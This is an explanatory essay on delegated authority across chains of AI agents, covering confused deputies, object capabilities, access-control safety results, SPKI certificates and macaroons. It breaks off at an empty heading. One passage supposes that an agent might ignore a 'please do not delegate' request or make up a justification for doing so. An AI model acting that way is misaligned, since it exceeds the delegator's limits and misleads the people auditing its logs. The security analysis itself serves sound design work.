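# Delegated authority as a continuing relationship: how permissions persist across chains of agents

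## What is delegated when one agent acts for another?

In computer security, delegation means that one party (the delegator) lets another (the delegate) act with some of its authority. A person delegates when she allows a calendar application to read her appointments, and a program delegates when it calls a second program and passes on the right to open a file. AI agents, which use tools and services to reach a user's goal, may also hand parts of the task to further agents that the user never chose. At the end of such a chain, a machine has to decide whether to carry out an operation, and the person whose file it affects may be several steps away. The machine could base its decision on something the last agent holds, such as a token, or on a relationship, meaning whether the user still backs the agent or whether the operation is still part of the job the user asked for.

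### Alice, Bob and Carol

Alice wants to copy her file X to Y, so she asks Bob, a backup agent. To make the copy, Bob calls a service that Carol runs. In *You've Got the Wrong Use Case*, Karp (2026) puts the three in separate companies, so Alice has never heard of Carol. The example belongs to a line of work that includes *Solving the Transitive Access Problem for the Services Oriented Architecture* (Karp and Li, 2010).

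Alice, Bob and Carol are principals. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, define a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and hence as the unit of accountability. It may be a person, a program or an agent. A privilege is one operation on one resource, written as a pair, so that (write, Y) is the privilege of writing to Y. The example starts from these sets:

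| Principal | Holds independently | Receives for the backup |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | (read, X), (write, X), (read, Y), (write, Y) | nothing |
| Bob | nothing relevant | (read, X), (write, Y), from Alice |
| Carol | (write, Z) | (read, X), (write, Y), from Bob |

A backup has to read X and write Y, so Alice gives Bob only (read, X) and (write, Y) and withholds (write, X) and (read, Y). In this narrowing, called attenuation, the delegate receives no more than the delegator held, and usually less. Bob passes both privileges to Carol because she needs both to make the copy. Karp considers it a risk that Bob holds privileges he has no use for.

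A principal's permissions cover only what it may do directly, while its authority covers everything it can bring about, including through others. In a mailing-list exchange in August, Karp (2026) gave the example of a service that updates a database when called. The caller has permission only to call the service, but has the authority to make the update. Mark Miller's thesis introduced this distinction and defined both terms informally; *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions.

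Writers on governance use "authority" differently. In *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, Bucci and Lu use it to mean the legitimate right to act, as opposed to the technical ability. Both uses are reasonable, but only Karp's terminology includes a word for the problem that arises when Alice can cause something she has no right to cause.

### Lists, tickets and tokens

The server that stores Y needs a way to check that Carol may write there. In what Saltzer and Schroeder call a list-oriented system, each resource has an access control list of the principals who may use it, and the server checks Y's list for Carol. In a ticket-oriented system, each principal keeps a set of unforgeable tickets, called capabilities, and Carol presents the one for Y. Karp's slides define a capability as an unforgeable, transferable permission to use the thing it designates. A capability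 for Y therefore permits an operation on the file as well as pointing to it, while the name "Y" only points to it.

In *Authorising Autonomous Agents at Scale*, Deville compares the two methods to the two ways of sharing a Google document. The owner can list the people who can open it, which gives control but requires approving each person. Or the owner can send a link that works for anyone who has it, which is easy to pass on but gives the owner no control over who ends up with it.

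Alice delegates differently under each method. With a list, she must be able to edit the entry for Y or find somebody who can, and Karp asks whether they will be available when she needs the change. With capabilities, she creates a narrower capability from her own and hands it over.

Some systems avoid this question by letting the agent pass for the user. OAuth is a family of standards that lets applications access a user's data without the user's password. One of its specifications, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes impersonation from delegation. If Bob impersonates Alice, nobody who receives the token can tell Bob from Alice within the rights it covers. If Bob acts by delegation, he keeps a separate identity and is understood to represent Alice, and the token typically names both.

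Deville argues that OAuth in practice mostly treats tokens as a form of impersonation. When several agents work under Alice's account, GitHub records their actions as "alice@company.com" and cannot identify which agent acted. Revoking one token may then break several agents.

Impersonation can also result when designers try to forbid delegation. Karp's *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern* describes a user who is allowed to query and update a database and wants a partly trusted program to run one query. If the system blocks delegation, the user cannot pass on only the right to query and may be tempted to hand over the full credential. The program would then also be able to update the database in the user's name.

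A token is either a bearer token or one that requires proof of possession. Jones and Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, define a bearer token as one that any party in possession of it can use in the same ways as any other. Someone who copies Bob's bearer token for Y can therefore write to Y. The usual defence is to require proof of possession, meaning evidence that the presenter controls a particular key or other artifact. Jones, Bradley and Tschofenig specify how to tie a token to a key so that the recipient can confirm cryptographically that the presenter has the key, which means a thief needs Bob's key as well as his token.

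Binding a token to a key establishes who is presenting it, but not for what purpose. Gallo (2026) points out in *Proof-of-Continuity* that a legitimate holder can still use a key-bound token for a request unrelated to the token's purpose.

Revocation is the withdrawal of previously delegated authority. When permissions are kept on a list, revoking one can be as simple as deleting an entry. Revoking a capability or token is harder because the delegate already holds it.

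### A request for Z

Suppose Alice now says "back up X to Z", perhaps by mistake or to cause harm. Bob passes on "copy X to Z". Carol's service reads X with the privilege that came from Alice, then opens Z for writing. Nobody in the chain gave Carol (write, Z), but she already has it, so a server that checks only whether Carol may write to Z will allow the copy.

In Deville's analysis, if Z belongs to Carol, she has overwritten her own file on a stranger's instruction. If Z belongs to someone else, Alice has caused an unauthorised change to a resource she does not control. Karp's slide on the case reads "Alice asked but Carol did it". Alice neither held nor delegated the privilege (write, Z), but she had authority over Z in Karp's sense because her request was enough to change the file.

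The server that holds Z is hard to blame. In a discussion of access policies in August 2025, Karp observed that the verifier, the component that checks a request, receives a legitimate request from Bob and cannot detect that Bob made it because Alice asked. With Carol at the end of the chain, the server is one step further from Alice's request. Carol can't easily make the check herself either, because she would have to find out whether Alice, a stranger from another company, may write to Z. If she refused every copy to Z, her service could not write there for people who are entitled to ask for it.

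### Hardy's compiler

The best-known case of this kind happened in about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Norman Hardy published it in 1988, with inessential details changed. Tymshare kept a Fortran compiler, FORT, in a system directory called SYSX. A user who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used, and wrote them to a file in SYSX called STAT. To allow this, the staff had given the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to files in its own directory. SYSX also held the billing records, in a file called BILL.

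One user learned the name of the billing file, BILL, and gave it as the file for debugging output. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL for writing. The operating system found the compiler's licence and opened the file, so the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

The licence is an example of ambient authority, which a program uses merely because of its identity or where it runs, without selecting it for the particular request. The compiler had the right to write to BILL although the user did not, and nothing in the compiler's request to the operating system showed that the user had chosen the file name.

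None of the obvious checks on output files would solve the problem. Rejecting files in other directories would block users who have good reasons to send output there. Rejecting files in SYSX could block someone with proper access to that directory, and the programmers wrote the code before the name SYSX existed. Checking only for BILL would leave the other sensitive files exposed, and the programmers would have to revise the compiler whenever someone added another.

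The compiler's code was correct until the staff added the licence. The compiler then ran with authority from two sources, the user and the licence, and had no way to specify which to use for a given file. Tymshare added a system call for choosing between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two, and things other than files also needed protecting. Hardy's remedy was for the user to supply a capability for the output file instead of its name.

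Gallo reduces the story to four conditions. A confused deputy occurs when there are a user U, a deputy D and a privilege (o, r), with o an operation and r a resource, such that:

1. U does not hold (o, r);
2. D holds (o, r);
3. U sends a request to D;
4. as a consequence of the request, D carries out (o, r).

In the Tymshare case, U is the user, D is the compiler and the privilege is (write, BILL). The backup case fits with Bob as U and Carol as D, because Bob lacks (write, Z) and Carol acts on his request. Alice never contacts Carol, so including her requires the third condition to cover a request that passes through Bob.

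The first condition needs more careful wording. Taken literally, all four conditions also hold for the statistics file, because the user is not allowed to write to STAT, the compiler is, and running the compiler causes it to write there. Nobody at Tymshare considered this a fault. Many services exist to do for their users, in a controlled way, what the users are not allowed to do directly.

Gallo allows for this by letting a principal's privileges include operations it is entitled to cause as well as those it performs itself. On that reading, any user of the compiler is entitled to cause an entry in STAT, but the user who named BILL was not entitled to cause that file to be overwritten. A confused deputy is then a program that, at another's request, uses its own authority to do something the requester was not entitled to cause. This definition classifies both cases correctly, but someone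 still has to decide what callers are entitled to cause for each service.

### Two pictures of valid authority

Proposals for handling such chains start from one of two pictures of what makes a delegate's act valid. In the object picture, the issuer creates something, such as a capability or a signed token, that carries a stated set of privileges and perhaps an expiry time. An act is valid if the presenter has a genuine, unexpired object (and the matching key, where the object requires one) and the operation is within the object's privileges. Nothing that happens between Alice and Bob after issue affects the decision. Deville describes OAuth's basic model this way, as "trust established at issuance, valid until expiration".

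In a chain of agents, Bob might use token exchange to trade the token he got from Alice for a new one suited to Carol's service. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues specify that the exchange is a one-time event and creates no "tight linkage" between the two tokens. If the issuer extends the life of the old token, the new one is not expected to last any longer. Whether revoking the old token also revokes the new one depends on the implementation.

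In the relationship picture, an act is valid only if a certain link holds when the act occurs. A token may be evidence that the link once existed, but the server has to establish that it exists now. Bucci and Lu, writing for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry standards group, argue for this because the delegator may revoke the grant before the act, conditions may change, or earlier acts may alter what the delegation still covers. A system that evaluates authority only when a session starts can go on acting on authority that has lapsed. They concede that checking at the time of use still leaves a gap, since a delegator may revoke at the moment the delegate acts.

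The difference between these pictures is whether the server keeps checking that the delegation still stands, not whether it uses tickets or lists. A server that reads an access list once, at login, and never rechecks it during the session fits the object picture. A server that accepts a token but checks with the issuer at every request that the delegation still stands fits the relationship picture. Proof of possession alone is not enough for the relationship picture, because it shows that Bob has the right key now but not whether the delegation between Alice and Bob is still in force.

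### Two senses of "continuing"

The claim that authority must "continue" until the moment of use is still ambiguous. It can mean continued backing, where the delegator still stands behind the delegate, or a continued task, where the particular act is still a step of the job that the delegator authorised. The two usually occur together, which is probably why people conflate them, but in the backup example one is present without the other.

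An agent can use a valid permission for something outside the task it was delegated for. Suppose Bob is still Alice's backup agent and she has withdrawn nothing. Dave, another of Bob's customers, asks Bob to store a file and gives Y as the destination, and Bob writes it there with the privilege that came from Alice. If the server checked with Alice, or with a register of her delegations, it would correctly find that Bob may write to Y, even though this write has no part in Alice's backup. Karp's slides describe a related problem, in which Alice and Dave have both given Bob access to X and an observer cannot tell which of them Bob is acting for.

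A task can also continue after the person who authorised it has withdrawn their backing. Suppose that at 9:00 Alice asks for her backup to Y, and Bob passes the job to Carol, whose service puts it in a queue. At 9:05 Alice ends her arrangement with Bob and withdraws both privileges. At 9:10 Carol's service reaches the job and writes to Y. An auditor could trace that write back, hop by hop, to Alice's request. The write is a step of the task she authorised, but she no longer backs it. Whether the copy should go ahead is a policy question, and Bucci and Lu call for governance frameworks to specify in advance whether actions already under way may finish.

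Gallo's work is about the continued task, and its central term is lineage, the ordered chain of steps by which one request caused another, back to its origin. *Beyond Proof of Possession* (Gallo, 2026) describes two requests in which the same agent presents the same key and the same token, but a write is admissible in only one because only one of the originating requests included it. Bob's two possible writes to Y, one for Alice and one for Dave, differ in the same way. A register that records only whether Alice still backs Bob is not enough to distinguish them, while a record of lineage alone would not show that Alice changed her mind at five past nine. A designer who adopts the relationship picture therefore has to choose whether the server should test the delegator's continued backing or the request's lineage, or accept the extra work of testing both.

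Even both together would not protect Z. When Alice says "back up X to Z", Bob acts for her, and Carol's write follows from Alice's request at every hop. But Alice did not have the privilege to overwrite Z and did not delegate it. A server that checked only whether each step followed from the one before would allow the overwrite. Gallo's proof-of-continuity model therefore requires the causal link and also that the set of privileges never grows from one hop to the next. Gallo acknowledges that this second requirement is not new and that capability tokens already meet it.

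## How do capabilities pass authority between programs?

Capabilities are older than Hardy's compiler. Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described them in 1966 for computers that ran many users' programs at once. These programs had to share files and procedures without damaging each other's work. In Dennis and Van Horn's design, each running computation has a list of capabilities, called the C-list. Each capability points to something the computation may use, such as a block of memory, and specifies what the computation may do with it, such as read it or run it as a program.

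A program refers to a capability by its place on a list, such as item 4, and never handles the pointer itself. The supervisor, the part of the system that enforces the rules, looks up the item. Only the supervisor can change the list, so a program cannot forge a capability by guessing an address. A computation can ask the supervisor to grant one of its capabilities to another computation that it has set up, but it cannot grant more than it holds. From the start, the design also allowed attenuation, which means restricting a capability when granting it, for example by letting the recipient run a procedure but not read it.

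The "enter" operation, which is closest to the backup example, lets a caller start a procedure that belongs to someone else. The caller passes one capability from its own list, and that capability may be a directory containing several others. The procedure then runs with its owner's list plus a copy of what the caller passed. If Bob's program entered Carol's copying procedure, the procedure would have Carol's capability for Z and Bob's capability for Y under different numbers, and Carol's code would have to specify which one to use for each write.

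### Four ways to get a reference

The object-capability model generalises this scheme. An object is a piece of a program with its own data and behaviour, and it can affect other objects only by sending them messages through references it holds. A reference identifies one object and lets the holder send it messages, so it is a capability in the sense used so far. Files are objects too, and Y responds to "read" and "write" much as Bob responds to "back up".

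An object can come to hold a reference in only four ways:

1. Initial conditions: it has the reference when the system starts. Alice starts with references to X, Y and Bob, Bob with one to Carol, and Carol with one to Z.
2. Parenthood: it creates a new object and at that moment has the only reference to it.
3. Endowment: its creator gives it some of the creator's own references when it comes into existence.
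4. Introduction: another object, which has references to both parties, sends it a message containing the reference.

The model excludes every other way of getting a reference, including turning a number or a file name into one. Ordinary Java breaks the rules because any code can import the library that opens files. Joe-E, a restricted version of Java, closes such loopholes.

Programs delegate authority mostly by introducing one object to another. Alice can give Bob a reference to Y only if she already has references to both, so a new connection can form only between objects that a chain of references already joined.

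### The backup with references

Alice's references to her files permit both reading and writing, which is more than Bob needs. She therefore creates two small objects. One holds a reference to X and responds only to "read", and the other holds a reference to Y and responds only to "write". She sends Bob references to both objects and asks him to copy from the first to the second. He forwards the request and both references to Carol. Her service can then read from one object and write to the other without the files' names or Alice's identity.

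Suppose Alice now asks for a copy to Z. Her message must include a reference to the destination, but she has none for Z, because she did not start with one, did not create Z, and nobody gave her one. Sending the name "Z" would not work, because the service accepts only references. A customer entitled to write to Z can send a reference to it, and the copy goes ahead. Carol no longer has to choose between exposing the file and refusing everyone who asks for it.

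This protection depends on how Carol wrote her service, which still holds its own reference to Z. If she added a feature that accepted file names and looked them up among her own references, Alice's request would overwrite Z again. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) acknowledges that making programs select their authority does not guarantee that they select well. It compares a careless deputy to someone who tries every key on the ring at a locked door. The attack becomes impossible only if naming a resource always supplies the authority to use it. Object references have this property, but a programmer can lose it by building a system of names on top of them.

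### Where can a reference end up?

Bob passed Alice's references to Carol without asking, and Alice may want to know who else could get them. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, stated this as a general problem that arises with both access lists and capabilities. They described a system's state as a matrix with a row for each subject (an active party, such as a program) and a column for each object. Each cell lists the rights the subject has to the object. Users change the matrix through a fixed set of commands. A command checks whether certain cells contain certain rights and, if they do, carries out a sequence of simple steps, such as adding or deleting a right, or creating or destroying a subject or object.

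A command leaks a right if it enters that right into a cell that did not contain it. A starting matrix is safe for the right if no sequence of commands can lead to a leak. A leak need not be bad, since sharing a file also counts as one. Alice can give away the right to write to Y, so any matrix that includes her is trivially unsafe for that right. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest removing the trusted subjects before asking whether the others could spread the right among themselves.

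They proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every system and every starting matrix. The proof constructs a protection system that imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer:

- Each subject stands for one cell of the machine's tape, and the right "own" links it to the next.
- The rights that a subject has to itself record the symbol in its cell and, if the machine is reading that cell, the machine's current state.
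- Each command changes these rights as the machine would change its tape, and creates a new subject when the machine needs more tape.

The right that represents the machine's final state then leaks if and only if the machine reaches that state. No algorithm can determine for every machine whether it will, so no algorithm can determine for every protection system whether it is safe.

Despite this result, safety can be decided in some cases. Harrison and colleagues showed that it is decidable when each command performs only one step, but they considered such systems too limited to be realistic. For instance, a single command could not both create a file and record its owner. Safety is also decidable if nobody can create anything, although the problem is then complete for polynomial space, so the time needed probably grows exponentially.

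In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li correct errors in two of the original paper's supporting arguments, but the main result stands. They also question the definition of a leak, under which restoring a deleted right counts as a leak even if the subject had that right at the start. They think it more natural to ask whether a subject can gain a right it lacked at the start, and they show that this version is also undecidable.

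A system with well-chosen rules can avoid the problem. *Chapter 3. Foundational Results*, from the textbook *Computer Security: Art and Science*, contrasts the undecidability result with work by Jones, Lipton and Snyder from the same year. They presented a system in which the time needed to decide safety grows only linearly with the system's size. Their approach became known as the take-grant model. It represents the state as a graph in which arrows show who has which rights over whom, and it allows four kinds of change:

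- A party with the right "take" over another can copy any right the other has.
- A party with the right "grant" over another can give it any right of its own.
- Any party can create a new object and have any rights over it.
- Any party can give up rights it has.

If the parties cooperate, rights can pass in either direction along a take or grant arrow. Suppose Bob can take rights from Alice but she can't take from him, and she wants his right to write to a file W. Alice creates an empty object N, over which she has both "take" and "grant". Bob takes the grant right over N from her and uses it to give N his right to W. Alice then takes that right from N. A similar method works against the direction of a grant arrow.

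If every party is active and willing to cooperate, a right can spread between any two parties joined by a path of take and grant arrows, whichever way the arrows point. A computer can easily check for such a path, even though the parties may create any number of new objects along the way. The conditions are more complicated when some objects are passive, but the check is still efficient.

As in the take-grant model, references in an object-capability system can travel only along existing connections. Alice's reference to Y could therefore spread, at most, to everyone Bob can reach directly or through others. In a sealed part of one computer, that may be a short list. If Bob is a company with many customers and suppliers, the limit is just as easy to determine but much less reassuring, because it includes so many parties.

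### What the word "capability" covers

By the time Miller, Yee and Shapiro wrote, many researchers believed that capability systems could not confine authority to a chosen group of programs or revoke it once given. Miller and colleagues argue that these beliefs arose because people used the word "capability" for several different models. They compare three of these with access lists:

| Property | Access lists | Capabilities as rows | Capabilities as keys | Object capabilities |
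|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a resource always conveys authority to use it | no | unspecified | no | yes |
| Subjects can create new subjects | no, in practice | yes, in practice | yes | yes |
| Each subject manages its own authorities | no, in practice | yes, in practice | yes | yes |
| A subject must select the authority it uses | no | no | yes | yes |
| Resources are also subjects | unspecified | unspecified | no | yes |
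| Passing authority requires access to the recipient | unspecified | unspecified | no | yes |
| Subjects can create new resources | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The "rows" model stores each row of the access matrix with its subject, whereas an access list stores a column with its resource. Both record the same matrix, but Miller and colleagues argue that they aren't equivalent, because a security model also needs rules for changing the matrix, and the two kinds of system have different rules. In the "keys" model, a capability is like a key that the holder can copy and give to anyone.

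They count Dennis and Van Horn's design, the operating systems Hydra, KeyKOS and EROS, and the programming language E as object-capability systems. Unix file descriptors, the numbers through which a program uses its open files, come close. "POSIX capabilities" share only the name, because they are a fixed set of flags for broad powers, such as changing the owner of any file on the system, and cannot single out one file. SPKI, a system of signed certificates, fits the keys model because a certificate's holder can give a copy to anyone.

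The common criticisms that capabilities cannot be confined or revoked are true of keys. Alice cannot confine a key if Bob can copy it for anyone he likes, and she cannot revoke a copy if the lock accepts every copy. With object capabilities, Bob can pass something on only to a recipient he already has a reference to. A designer can therefore confine a group of programs by making sure that no references connect the group to the outside.

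Boebert made the best-known argument against this in 1984. He considered a system with two levels of secrecy, in which high-level programs may read low-level data but must not write to it. A low-level program has a capability to write to a low-level memory segment, and it stores that capability in the segment itself. A high-level program can then read the capability and use it to write secrets to the segment, where low-level programs can read them.

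Miller and colleagues accept that the attack works if a program that can read data can also read capabilities. But most capability systems treat these as separate operations, so the designer can let high-level programs read low-level data without letting them read capabilities. The attack succeeds where a capability is only a string of bits, unless the designers take extra precautions. It is therefore more relevant to agents that exchange tokens as text than to programs inside KeyKOS.

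Miller and colleagues reject the claim that capabilities are irrevocable. Alice can give Bob a reference to a forwarder, an object that passes his messages on to another object until she tells it to stop. Bob then still has his reference, but neither he nor anyone he passed it to can use it to reach the other object. The idea goes back to Redell's 1974 doctoral thesis. Miller and Shapiro explain in *Paradigm Regained* why earlier "proofs" missed such possibilities. Those analyses assumed that access could be controlled only through the arrangement of references, so they ignored what the objects receiving messages might do with them.

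These replies did not convince everyone. Miller (2003) reported in *Notice of New Thread*, a mailing-list post, that the Usenix Security conference had rejected the paper. Frantz (2015), in a mailing-list post named after the paper, *Capability Myths Demolished*, quotes Jerry Leichter's objection that it "cheats a bit" by answering complaints with extensions to the capability model. The objection seems unfair to the reply on revocation, since a forwarder is an ordinary object that the basic rules allow anyone to create. It is stronger against the reply on confinement, which depends on a distinction between data and capabilities that Boebert's description did not include. Miller and colleagues can fairly say that most real systems make this distinction, but a designer still has to check that a particular system does.

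### Is a capability an object handed over?

The object picture of delegation, in which only what Alice issued to Bob counts, describes a key or a signed certificate fairly well, at least if nobody later checks whether the issuer has withdrawn it. It also matches Gallo's contrast between possession and continuity.

In an object-capability system, a reference connects two live objects. Bob uses his reference by sending a message, and the object at the other end responds when the message arrives. It can carry out the request, refuse it, narrow it or record it. If Alice has put a forwarder between Bob and Y, she is still part of every write he makes. She could program the forwarder to allow only one write, or to stop working at six o'clock, and Bob's reference would look the same to him.

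Possession still matters, because Bob can't send the message without the reference. Alice also has to plan ahead, because the model provides no general way to take back her direct reference to Y once she gives it to Bob. So the same system can implement either picture of delegation, depending on whether she passes on the file itself or an object she controls.

Dennis and Van Horn's design gave the delegator even more control than this. Its "ungrant" operation let one computation erase a capability from the list of another that it had set up. They intended it for clearing away unneeded entries after a program under test went wrong, but it is an exception to the statement by Miller and colleagues that only the holder of a capability can remove it. The first capabilities were entries in a list that another computation could edit, so handing one over did not put it entirely under the recipient's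 control.

### Recording who is responsible

In a basic object-capability system, a write message to Y does not identify its sender. If Bob and Carol both have the reference that Alice made, she can't tell which of them was responsible for a write. Access lists do better here because the system has to know who is making a request before it can check the list.

In 2007, Miller, Donnelley and Karp designed a protocol called Horton to track responsibility for requests without giving up capabilities. Each party reaches another's objects through a pair of intermediaries, which label every request with the party responsible for it. When Bob passes his access to Y on to Carol, the intermediary on Y's side creates a separate path for her, associates it with her identity and records that Bob introduced her. It then seals the new reference so that only Carol can open it. Otherwise Bob could use it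 himself, and Carol would be blamed for his requests.

Alice, who owns Y, can now see which writes Carol is responsible for and can cut off Carol's path without affecting Bob's. Whether an ordinary request succeeds still depends on having a working reference, not on identity. If Bob relays Carol's requests through his own path instead of introducing her, Horton records them under Bob's name. That seems to assign responsibility correctly, since he chose to act for her, but it also means that Horton can record only the delegations that people make openly.

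### Should a system forbid further delegation?

Alice might prefer that Bob not pass her references on at all. SPKI certificates include a setting that forbids further delegation, and other systems limit the number of hops or the choice of recipients. Karp argues that such limits usually make a system less secure. If Bob can't give Carol a narrower credential, he may share his full one, as in Karp's database example. If he can't share that either, he can relay her requests. In both cases the log shows Bob, so Alice knows less about who is using her files than if she had allowed the delegation.

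Karp also objects that a block requires Alice to know how Bob runs his business. A limit of three hops may suit every current use, but it breaks the service when Bob adds a security step that needs a fourth. A restriction on recipients can do the same when he reorganises his company. Karp would replace the block with a request, "Please do not delegate", and let Bob record a reason when he has to ignore it. Alice can then review the exceptions in the logs and see whether her policy needs changing. His evidence is his experience as a consultant, and he gives no figures for how often blocked users share credentials instead.

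DIF's *Delegated Authority Evaluations v1.0 Preview* (2026), a draft by a working group of the Decentralized Identity Foundation, agrees with Karp, though he is one of its contributors. The group doesn't count the lack of a no-delegation rule against any system it evaluates, but acknowledges that people often ask for one. The draft's introduction nevertheless suggests a good reply to Karp when it observes that AI agents, unlike people, "can't be deterred by post-facto punishments or personal consequences". Karp's polite request relies on most people wanting to follow the rules and explaining themselves when they don't. An agent might ignore the request or make up a justification, and a log entry would give it no reason to behave differently next time.

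The other half of Karp's argument, that people will share credentials, may also be weaker for agents. DIF recommends keeping an agent's keys outside the agent, in a more predictable component that uses them on its behalf. If that component works as intended, an agent that can't delegate can't hand over its key either. Bob could still relay requests for others, but every request would pass through him, so if Alice withdrew his authority, she would stop them too. For some owners, that would be a good reason to block delegation.

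Still, a block of this kind does not stop Carol from using Y if Bob is willing to relay her requests, and it prevents him from giving her less authority than he has. The only reliable way to stop him from relaying them is to cut the connection between the two, as in a confined system. This isn't an option in the backup example, because Bob has to reach Carol to get the copy made.

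## How do signed tokens carry authority along a chain of agents?

Alice, Bob and Carol work in separate companies, so no single operating system can keep their programs from forging capabilities. Bob can send Carol only a string of bits, which anyone could have invented or altered. Signed tokens rely on cryptography instead. The sender attaches a value that only someone with the right key could have computed, and the server that stores Y checks the value before allowing the write.

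### Certificates that reduce to one statement

The issuer of an SPKI certificate signs it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. *SPKI Certificate Theory* (Ellison, 1999) illustrates delegation with a firewall that protects a US Department of Defense network. With an access list, the firewall would have to store the name of everyone who may pass, and rules about who may edit which part of the list. With certificates, its list needs only one entry, which lets the Secretary of Defense delegate all access. The Secretary issues certificates to subordinates, who issue certificates to theirs, until an enlisted man receives permission to use one protocol. The firewall has no record of him, so he presents the whole chain of certificates, and the firewall determines what the chain permits.

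To do this, the firewall treats each certificate as a statement with five parts. These are the issuer I, the subject S who receives the permission, a delegation bit D, the permission A and the validity period V. The delegation bit is true if the subject may pass the permission on. Two statements combine by this rule:

(I₁, S₁, D₁, A₁, V₁) + (I₂, S₂, D₂, A₂, V₂) → (I₁, S₂, D₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, V₁ ∩ V₂)

The rule applies only if S₁ = I₂, meaning the subject of the first statement issued the second. D₁ must also be true, and neither intersection may be empty. The intersection of two validity periods runs from the later start to the earlier end. A permission is a list, and each added item restricts it further, so (file Y) permits all operations on Y, and its intersection with (file Y write) is (file Y write).

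In the backup example, the chain for Y might look like this:

| Statement | Issuer | Subject | May delegate | Permission | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry on the server's list | server | Alice | yes | (file Y) | always |
| Alice's certificate | Alice | Bob | yes | (file Y write) | 9:00–18:00 |
| Bob's certificate | Bob | Carol | no | (file Y) | 12:00–24:00 |
| Result | server | Carol | no | (file Y write) | 12:00–18:00 |

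Bob's certificate offers Carol every operation on Y until midnight, which is more than Alice gave him. The intersection limits Carol to what Alice gave Bob. If he had offered Carol a permission for Z instead, the intersection would be empty and the chain would fail. The server therefore doesn't have to trust Bob to write a suitably narrow certificate.

SPKI's designers disagreed about the delegation bit. Some wanted no control over delegation, for much the same reasons Karp gives today. The group kept the bit because some issuers need it. Ellison's example is the US Commerce Department, which might let a manufacturer declare its own software exportable but would want a direct legal agreement with each manufacturer. The group also assumed that people would guard their keys and that a lack of network connections might prevent relaying. The last assumption is hard to apply to AI agents, which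 are usually online.

The original design used a number instead of the bit to limit how many times a permission could be passed on. The group dropped the number because nobody could predict the right value, since even creating a temporary key for a laptop uses up a level. A limit on depth also does little to stop a permission from spreading, because Bob could still issue certificates to a thousand others.

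The result in the last row of the table includes only the server and Carol, although the calculation depended on Alice and Bob. The server can issue this result as a new certificate, which Carol could use without the rest of the chain. SPKI checks every link, but the server has to keep the original certificates for anyone to find out later who involved Carol.

### Macaroons: adding conditions with a keyed hash

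Flexible certificates of this kind have seen little use in cloud services. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues suggest in *Macaroons* (2014) that this is because of the certificates' complexity and the computation and coordination they require. Most services use simple bearer tokens, which the holder cannot narrow. A macaroon is a bearer token that lets the holder add conditions, or "caveats", to limit what it authorizes without contacting the server.

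The construction uses HMAC, a keyed hash. It takes a key and a message and produces a short value that nobody can compute without the key. Someone who sees the value cannot work back to the key. For the backup to Y, the steps are:

1. The file server chooses a secret root key k and a random identifier n, and computes the first signature, s₀ = HMAC(k, n).
2. It adds the caveat "file = Y", using s₀ as the key for the next signature: s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "file = Y"). It sends Alice the identifier, the caveat and s₁, but not s₀.
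3. Alice adds "operation = write" and computes s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "operation = write"). She sends Bob the identifier, both caveats and s₂.
4. Bob adds "time < 18:00" and computes s₃ = HMAC(s₂, "time < 18:00"). He sends Carol the identifier, all three caveats and s₃.

Carol sends the server what she received. The server uses the identifier to look up k, recomputes the signatures in order and compares the last one with s₃. If they match, the list of caveats is intact. The server then checks her request against each caveat and refuses it if the file is not Y, the operation is not a write or the time is past six o'clock.

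Carol could add a fourth caveat because s₃ is all she needs to compute the next signature. To remove Bob's time limit, or change it from "18:00" to "24:00", she would need s₂, which Bob used as a key but did not send her. She can't calculate it from s₃. Adding a caveat can't give her more authority, because the server requires all of them to hold. If she added "operation = read", no request could satisfy both that and Alice's "operation = write".

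Alice would prepare a second macaroon for reading X in the same way. Neither she nor Bob has to ask the server for a narrower token, and Bob doesn't have to relay Carol's requests. Bob keeps his own macaroon, which has no time limit, so his caveat restricts Carol but not him.

Unlike a certificate, a macaroon can be checked only with the root key, which the server must keep secret because anyone who has it could make a macaroon with any caveats. Bob therefore cannot check whether the macaroon he received from Alice is genuine, and he may not learn that it is fake until Carol's write fails. Birgisson and colleagues concede that macaroons have no real advantage over systems like SPKI except efficiency and ease of adoption. A macaroon also doesn't record who added each caveat, so the server can see that someone limited the time but not that it was Bob.

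### A condition that someone else has to confirm

The file server can itself check conditions such as the time or the name of a file, but other conditions depend on information it doesn't have. Birgisson and colleagues handle these with the "third-party caveat", which they regard as their main innovation.

Suppose Alice's company runs a register of open backup jobs, and she wants the macaroon to work only while her job is open. She chooses a fresh key r and encrypts both r and the condition "Alice's job is open" so that only the register can read them. She also encrypts r using the macaroon's current signature as the key. She puts both encrypted pieces in a new caveat, computes the next signature and sends the macaroon to Bob.

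Before writing to Y, Carol sends the first piece to the register. If the job is open, the register replies with a second macaroon whose root key is r. It can add its own caveats, such as a one-minute limit on the reply's validity. Carol sends both macaroons to the file server. As the server recomputes the chain of signatures, it reaches the one Alice used to encrypt r. It decrypts r with that signature and uses r to check the register's reply.

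Carol must also bind the reply to the main macaroon, for example by hashing their two signatures together. Otherwise a dishonest server she contacted by mistake could reuse the reply to satisfy the same caveat in a macaroon of its own. Adriana López-Alt wrote security proofs for three versions of the construction. The proofs showed that the encryption must also be authenticated, meaning that the recipient can detect tampering.

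The file server needs no direct relationship with the register and no information about backup jobs. If Alice closes the job at 9:05, Carol cannot get a fresh reply for a write at 9:10, although one she already has may still be valid. A macaroon with only a time limit fits the object picture of delegation, whereas one with this kind of caveat makes each write depend on a condition that must still hold. Alice therefore chooses between the two pictures by the conditions she attaches, just as she did by choosing between a direct reference and a forwarder.

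### What does binding a token to a key add?

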